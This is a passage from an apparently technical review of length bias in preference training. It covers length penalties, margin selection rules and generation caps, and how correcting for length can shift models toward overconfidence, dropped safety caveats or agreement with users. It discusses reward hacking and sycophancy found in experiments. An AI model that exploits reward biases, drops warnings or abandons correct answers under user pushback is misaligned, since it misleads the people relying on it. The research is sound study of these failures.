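The length penalty made answers 42% shorter. It raised the length-controlled win rate by about seven points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven, to the level of ordinary DPO on existing pairs. Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard favours long answers and needs a length-controlled version. As evidence, they note that the policy trained with UltraRM, a reward model with a stronger length bias, wrote the longest answers and outscored the concise policy. However, the UltraRM policy scored well below the 656-length policy, so length alone does not determine the score. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult, mostly technical queries, and the concise policy may have left out material needed to answer them.

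Without a length penalty, the trained policy's answers were much longer than the SFT model's, even though the reward model had little length bias. The average within-prompt correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM. Taking the best and worst of many samples for three rounds can magnify a small correlation, and the DPO objective may have contributed to the increase in length.

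A length penalty also leaves the reward model's other faults in place. Zhao and colleagues tested a reward model with a length penalty on human preference pairs. It was right on 79.8% of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 59.0% of those where they preferred the shorter one. In best-of-*n* selection, their debiased reward model favoured short answers more strongly than the penalised one did.

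### Setting the cost from the pairs themselves

A developer can choose the cost by looking at the pairs it produces. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started from models that had already gone through DPO. Such a model supplies a reward of its own, β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the model it started from. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, subtracted α points per character, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Then they searched for the α that minimises

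$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big]\,\right|$$

The length penalty α is tuned using the absolute value of the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers. Trying a new α takes little compute because it only re-ranks answers that already have scores. With no penalty, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a penalty of 0.023 points per character, they were 21 characters shorter. This penalty is 23 times the one in *RLHF Workflow*, but the two rewards are on different scales. The policy was then trained on the pairs with DPO.

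The method needs many prompts because the length difference for a single prompt can jump when the penalty changes slightly. In the egg example, a penalty of 0.006 per token pairs the chosen 70-token answer with the rejected 10-token fragment, a difference of +60. At 0.0065, the 340-token answer becomes the rejected one, and the difference is −270. The difference changes smoothly only when averaged over thousands of prompts. Even then, equal average lengths don't guarantee length-balanced data, because the longer answer could be chosen in most pairs, where the lengths differ slightly, and rejected in a few where they differ greatly.

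GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting policies, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, with the AlpacaEval baseline.

| Cost per character | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.023 (tuned) | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.046 (doubled) | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

With the tuned length penalty, answers became 18% shorter and both win rates rose, so a judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain the gains. Doubling the penalty cut answers to 876 characters and pushed the raw win rate below the 10.7% Zephyr scored before this training. The benefit was less clear when half of the training pairs came from the original preference dataset, because the tuned penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.9% to 19.0% but lowered the raw rate from 19.1% to 17.7%.

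Chen and colleagues also compared penalizing length during selection with adding a length term to the DPO loss, for which they used pairs selected without a penalty. With the stronger of two settings for the loss term, answers averaged 2,030 characters and both win rates were about 16%. Penalizing length during selection gave win rates about three points higher at nearly the same length. This lead is modest and comes from one model, and a finer search over settings for the loss term might have narrowed it.

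### The shortest answer within a margin

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced a margin rule for a Llama 3 model that scores its own answers out of five. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and judged each one eleven times, and the average judgment became the score *S*. An answer counted as one of the best if

$$S \ge S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

where ρ now stands for the width of the margin as a share of the range of scores. The shortest of these answers became the chosen one. The rejected answer was the longest of those equally close to the lowest score. Defining the margin as a share of the range avoids having to set it in points, which mean different things for different judges.

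The rule does not guarantee pairs of similar length. With ρ at 0.2, the margin for the eight egg answers is 0.46 points. The 110-token answer becomes the chosen answer, but "Eleven minutes" is the only candidate for rejection, so the chosen answer is still 100 tokens longer than the rejected one.

The researchers varied the margin in the fourth round of a simpler version of their method, which did not train the model to judge answers. They also tried simply filtering out answers over 2,500 characters. GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval.

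| Selection rule in round four | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before this round | 1,967 | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| Highest score (ρ = 0) | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 33.3% | 32.9% |

With 805 prompts, differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The widest margin shortened answers by 12% compared with no margin and lowered the raw win rate by four points, but barely changed the length-controlled rate. GPT-4 may have preferred the longer answers for their length or for their extra content. The filter limited length about as well as the narrow margin but scored lower on both measures. It removes the longest answers, but the judge can still favour length among the rest.

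The right margin also changed with the judge. In the full method, which also trains the model's judging, ρ had to be 0.4 to shorten answers from 2,212 characters (with no margin) to 2,003. The policy trained with ρ = 0.4 won 39.4% of comparisons by either measure.

None of these studies included a human comparison of policies trained with and without a length-aware selection rule. Dong and colleagues used human evaluation on some randomly chosen prompts when deciding which model to present, but they report no numbers. In their work on repeated DPO rounds, Liu and colleagues list using GPT-4 instead of human judges as a limitation.

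### Dropping long answers from the batch

PPO has no pairs to select, but a developer can remove long answers before the update. Singhal and colleagues replaced every answer over a length threshold with a random answer from the same batch. The thresholds were 124 tokens for WebGPT, 224 for Stack and 74 for RLCD. PPO then neither encourages nor discourages the long answers.

On WebGPT, the policy's answers averaged 127 tokens, compared with 230 for standard PPO. The panel of model judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 48% of the time, effectively a tie, even though the policy had achieved less than half of standard PPO's gain in reward. The rest of that gain apparently had little effect on the judges' preferences.

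Training failed on Stack and RLCD, where the reward did not rise. The Stack threshold was only 10% above the SFT model's average length, so the rule probably replaced many ordinary answers with duplicates of others. But a tight threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because the RLCD threshold was about 25% above the average, similar to the one on WebGPT. Length penalties had also failed on Stack.

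Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) applies a relative length limit in GRPO. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) sampled a group of answers to each problem, kept the shortest few, computed advantages among those alone and gave the rest an advantage of zero. If GFPO kept the shortest four of the eight egg answers, the 110-token answer, the longest of the four, would have the highest reward and therefore the largest advantage. The update would still favour that answer, so the filter can hold length down only if it removes enough of the longer ones.

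Their results fit this. They trained Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning model on mathematics problems. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, its responses averaged 9,500 tokens before reinforcement learning and 13,000 after GRPO with groups of eight. Keeping the shortest six of eight responses reduced the average only to 12,900 tokens. Keeping the shortest four of 24 reduced it to 11,000, with accuracy of 72.3% compared with 72.1% for GRPO. This required three times as many samples per problem during training, but the samples were shorter, which partly offset the extra computation.

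Keeping the eight of 16 answers with the most reward per token went further, to 10,200 tokens and 71.7%. Wrong answers can have negative rewards, and dividing a negative reward by a greater length brings it closer to zero. Some long wrong answers therefore stay in the group, where GRPO discourages them, whereas the shortest-answers rule would have excluded them.

The method may not carry over to other models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared length controls on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and failed to reproduce GFPO's shortening effect. Both studies measured the correctness of answers that consist mostly of reasoning text, so they provide no evidence about how helpful people would find shorter chat answers.

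### Generation caps

Nearly every training run has a maximum generation length, mainly to save computation. Unlike a selection limit, it cuts off an answer mid-sentence and keeps the beginning. With a cap of 100 tokens, the first half of the 200-token egg answer would stay in the batch.

Whether a cap shortens answers depends on how the developer scores the answers it cuts off. A reward model may still give a high score to a promising first half, in which case training does not push the policy to finish sooner. Singhal and colleagues capped answers at 156 tokens when they trained with PPO on WebGPT. At test time the cap was 256, and the trained policy averaged 230 tokens. It had learned to write long answers, and the answers cut off in training had not taught it to stop.

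On problems with checkable answers, a response that reaches the length limit before giving its final answer usually gets no reward. This creates some pressure to be brief, but the pressure seems weak. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training a small reasoning model under a tighter length limit shortened its output only marginally, while rewarding correct answers for being shorter than the group's other correct answers shortened it substantially. Both methods largely preserved accuracy.

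A developer can strengthen the pressure of a length cap by penalizing responses that exceed it. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a response that exceeds the maximum length gets a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. The researchers chose this penalty because about 10% of the model's responses in early experiments ran on with excessive repetition. The penalty suits responses stuck in a loop, but it also makes a quick wrong answer score better than an overlong response that was close to a correct solution.

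## Side effects of penalising length on accuracy and confidence

Answers that differ in length usually differ in other ways too. Longer ones tend to contain more detail and more qualifications, and telling users that they are wrong takes more words than agreeing with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length can therefore push training towards another flaw, such as overconfidence. The researchers call this reward bias substitution.

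### How a penalty on length changes other features

The formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen. Let *h*(*y*) be some other measurable feature of an answer, such as the number of hedges ("may", "probably"). If the developer raises the cost α per token slightly, the policy's average *h* on a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[h]}{d\alpha} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,\ell)}{\beta}$$

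where the covariance is taken over the policy's own answers to that prompt. If the longer answers contain more hedges, hedging falls. If the answers that side with the user are shorter, they become more common. Both effects occur even when the reward model is neutral about hedging and agreement.

A reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a cautious sentence lowers an answer's score by 0.1 points for its tone but raises it by 0.1 points for its length. The policy then has no reason to drop the sentence. Once a penalty cancels the length bonus, only the deduction for tone remains, and the policy learns to sound certain.

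Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models penalised hedging. They wrote each answer in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the answer was wrong, every model tended to score the confident form higher. Hedging only the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. The extra words can't explain this, because the older DeBERTa model tends to score long answers higher and still gave the short, confident ones higher scores.

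The evidence on agreement is more mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users who asked whether they had behaved badly and were judged at fault by other users. Responses that a model judge classed as endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers instead classed responses by the verdict each model gave when asked separately, the difference was only 15 characters and could have been due to chance. However, reward models do sometimes favour agreement. Fein and colleagues' five models favoured a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

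### Twelve training runs with GRPO

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested for the effect in the GRPO experiment mentioned earlier, which trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and a Skywork reward model scored the answers. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each setting and the four zero-penalty runs as the control. The policy wrote four answers per prompt, each at most 256 tokens long.

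They then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, checked the answers against the reference answers. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
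|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones when a user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

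The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with the control. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by four points. Neither changed after training without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change. MMLU accuracy held steady, which suggests that the policies had not lost knowledge generally. Agreement with users did not change significantly.

The strongest length penalty lowered accuracy more than it raised confidence. Average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest one. Of that 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from additional wrong answers and 0.04 from higher confidence.

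It is unclear why penalising long answers would make a model worse at trivia, since a guess and a probability take few words. The policies may have declined more questions, which would count as wrong answers. The researchers think this unlikely, but they did not count refusals. Results also varied widely between runs. The 95% interval for the accuracy of 0.41 is 0.29 to 0.52, so one or two bad runs could account for much of the drop.

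The milder penalty did much less harm. It kept answers close to their length before training, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were borderline statistically significant. The damage was clear when a penalty pushed answers well below their starting length. Rescaled rewards also lost part of their benefit in that range in the GRPO retest described earlier.

This is still a single experiment with one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Neither people nor models judged whether the shorter answers to ordinary instructions were more or less helpful. The researchers also didn't count hedges in those answers or test whether the reward model favoured confident ones during training. They infer this preference from earlier work, including that of Fein and colleagues. The reward model has other faults that could lower accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an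 audit by Zifan Wang and colleagues in which the reward model favoured invented supporting details that a model judge disfavoured.

### Short answers and factual accuracy

The experiment did not include a policy that reached 170 tokens without the penalty, such as one prompted to be brief, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of being short. Evidence from prompting suggests that shortness alone does not make answers less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker built on a language model split each biography into single facts and looked them up in Wikipedia, then on Google if Wikipedia didn't support them. Its verdicts matched human annotators' on 89% of a sample of 786 facts.

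In 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% in 500-word ones. For descriptions of 140 other topics, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has nearly nine times as many errors as a 100-word one, but also nearly five times as many correct facts.

When Zhao and colleagues put a false fact in the opening sentence of a biography, the rest was about as accurate as before. They conclude that the model gives its most reliable facts first and less certain ones later. A model instructed to be brief can therefore keep the most reliable ones. A policy trained with a length penalty instead learns what to leave out from the reward, which may favour keeping other content.

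The share of correct facts also doesn't measure omissions, so a biography can score 100% without mentioning that its subject went to prison for fraud.

### Displacement and over-penalising

When a model trained with a length penalty omits useful information, it is hard to tell whether the penalty is too strong or has replaced one flaw with another. Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The answer gives a dose, adds a 20-token caveat that people on blood thinners should ask a doctor, and ends with 20 tokens of good wishes. A useful penalty would remove the good wishes and keep the caveat. Whether any penalty can do this depends on how much each part adds to the reward model's score.

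| Reward model | Points for the caveat | Points for the good wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about caution | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Marks caution down | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If we ignore the KL penalty, the policy keeps a sentence only if it adds more reward than the length penalty subtracts. With the neutral reward model, any length penalty between 0.005 and 0.02 points per token removes the good wishes and keeps the caveat. A penalty of 0.03 is too large and removes both, but reducing it fixes this.

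With the reward model that gives lower scores to cautious answers, a length penalty of 0.003 removes the caveat and leaves the good wishes. No penalty strength removes the good wishes and leaves the caveat. The penalty has exposed a second flaw in the reward, and changing the penalty's strength won't fix it.

An answer can lose its warning for users on blood thinners because the length penalty is too strong or because the reward model disfavours caution. The answer sounds more certain in both cases, so the cause can't be inferred from a rise in confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* classifies a loss of quality as substitution if another unwanted feature also changes, and as overcorrection if none does. By that rule, an excessive penalty that removes caveats counts as substitution even if the reward model is neutral about caution.

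Testing a length penalty at several strengths is more informative than testing it at one. The researchers recommend this whenever a correction fails to improve quality, to see whether a weaker version would have worked. Their three settings don't show this, because TriviaQA accuracy doesn't measure whether padding was removed, so even an ideal length penalty might have left the score unchanged.

### Why tests on fixed answers are not enough

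Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as held-out preference pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score from such a test can reliably show whether the correction removed the flaw or just moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

In the proof, each answer has three numbers: its length, one other surface feature and its quality. The reward model adds them, and the correction removes length from the sum. The proof uses four starting policies, which differ only in how length relates to the other two numbers in their answers. The test answers are the same for all four, so the test scores are too. But training changes what each policy writes, and the covariance formula gives a different result for each.

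| Correlation of length with the other feature | Correlation of length with quality | Effect on the other feature | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | none | rises | Real fix |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | falls | rises | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | slightly positive | falls | falls | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | none | falls | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps a policy if its long answers are its worst, but hurts it if they are its best. Developers can't tell which is true of their policy from a fixed test set, because the policy didn't write the answers in it.

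The definition of "substitution" counts a change in either direction, although the word suggests that another flaw grows. In the third row, the other feature falls. It would grow if the sign of that correlation were reversed, and the proof would still work.

The theorem shows that these cases can occur, but not how often. It also requires test answers that differ from the policy's own. A developer who tests on answers sampled from the starting policy and knows β can use the formula for the optimal policy to reweight those answers and estimate the effect of training. The estimate is poor when training leads to answers that the starting policy almost never gave.

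Fixed tests still have some predictive value. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and used other reward models to judge quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-*n* answers and 0.61 with the quality of PPO policies.

The researchers recommend that developers test a correction by running best-of-*n* or a short PPO or GRPO run with and without it, then comparing the answers on quality and at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. They also recommend using two or more starting policies and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the rewards, since a smaller spread acts like a stronger KL penalty.

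A second theorem shows that measuring quality and the other features in this way is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, because the researchers define the outcomes by those same measurements. In practice, measuring the quality of open-ended answers brings back the problem of biased judges, and a test that finds no problem covers only the features the developer thought to measure.

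### A re-test of a published length correction

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the curve-fitting correction mentioned earlier, which needs no training and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers. The correction assumes that average true quality is the same at every length, so it also removes credit for useful detail.

In its developers' own tests, the correction raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. Changes for individual models ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of about nine. DPO on the corrected rewards also improved length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which uses a model judge.

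In the re-test from *Reward Bias Substitution*, each of the five reward models picked the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. The next table shows the correlation between reward and length within each prompt, before and after the correction. The win rate, judged by a model and adjusted for length, compares answers picked with and without the correction.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Accuracy, GSM8K |
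|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

With the four recent reward models, the correction favoured shorter answers to general instructions and longer solutions to maths problems. This is probably because the curve combines answers to different prompts. Hard maths problems need longer solutions, and models get more of them wrong, so the reward can fall as length rises across problems. Subtracting a falling curve then raises the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones for the same problem.

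The practical harm was mostly small. Win rates stayed within two points of 50%, and only the Allen Institute model lost much accuracy on maths. The re-test used a single untuned setting and only best-of-*n* selection, so it shows that the correction can go wrong but doesn't overturn the DPO results Huang and colleagues reported. It also didn't measure confidence or other side effects, so it can't distinguish displacement from overcorrection.

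Three of the researchers had also worked with Fein and colleagues on an alternative correction, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal activity. It did better in the same comparison, with win rates above 50% for four of the five models and 46.2% for the Allen Institute's model.

### Thirty published methods

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and concludes that none reports enough to establish that its correction succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes only from the re-test. Another twelve report better policies but not the full set of side effects. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy's answers were.

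A method can fail this standard and still work, because the standard depends on what researchers reported. The survey also treats judges' win rates as evidence of quality. Singhal and colleagues trained a length-balanced policy on RLCD, and the survey counts it as a loss because model judges preferred standard PPO. But the balanced policy's answers were shorter, and the judges may have favoured longer answers.

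The survey reports human ratings for one of the twelve more promising methods, Shen and colleagues' two-model approach. Judges preferred the resulting policy to ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. This is encouraging evidence about helpfulness, but overall preferences reflect a loss of accuracy only if the judges notice the errors.

### Whether graders catch more errors in shorter answers

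Graders might catch more of the errors in a shorter answer because they have less to check. No one seems to have tested this directly on the people who grade answers in RLHF. In a small experiment on reasoning problems by Friedman and colleagues, readers rejected wrong conclusions most often when answers were of medium length.

The closest evidence on graders concerns tone rather than length. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously and had crowdworkers mark errors in the answers. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, and did so more for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

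The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers. The gap between the two counts may have narrowed simply because people distrust tentative writing, whether or not it is wrong. So although the cautious answers also tended to be shorter, this does not show that people catch more errors in short text.

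If a length penalty removes hedges, it makes answers both shorter and more assertive, and readers' added trust could cancel any benefit from having less to check. This problem might not show up in overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality score, and factual errors lowered that score much less than refusals did. To test the effect of length directly, researchers could plant the same error in a long and a short version of an answer, keep the tone the same, and count how often graders mark the error.
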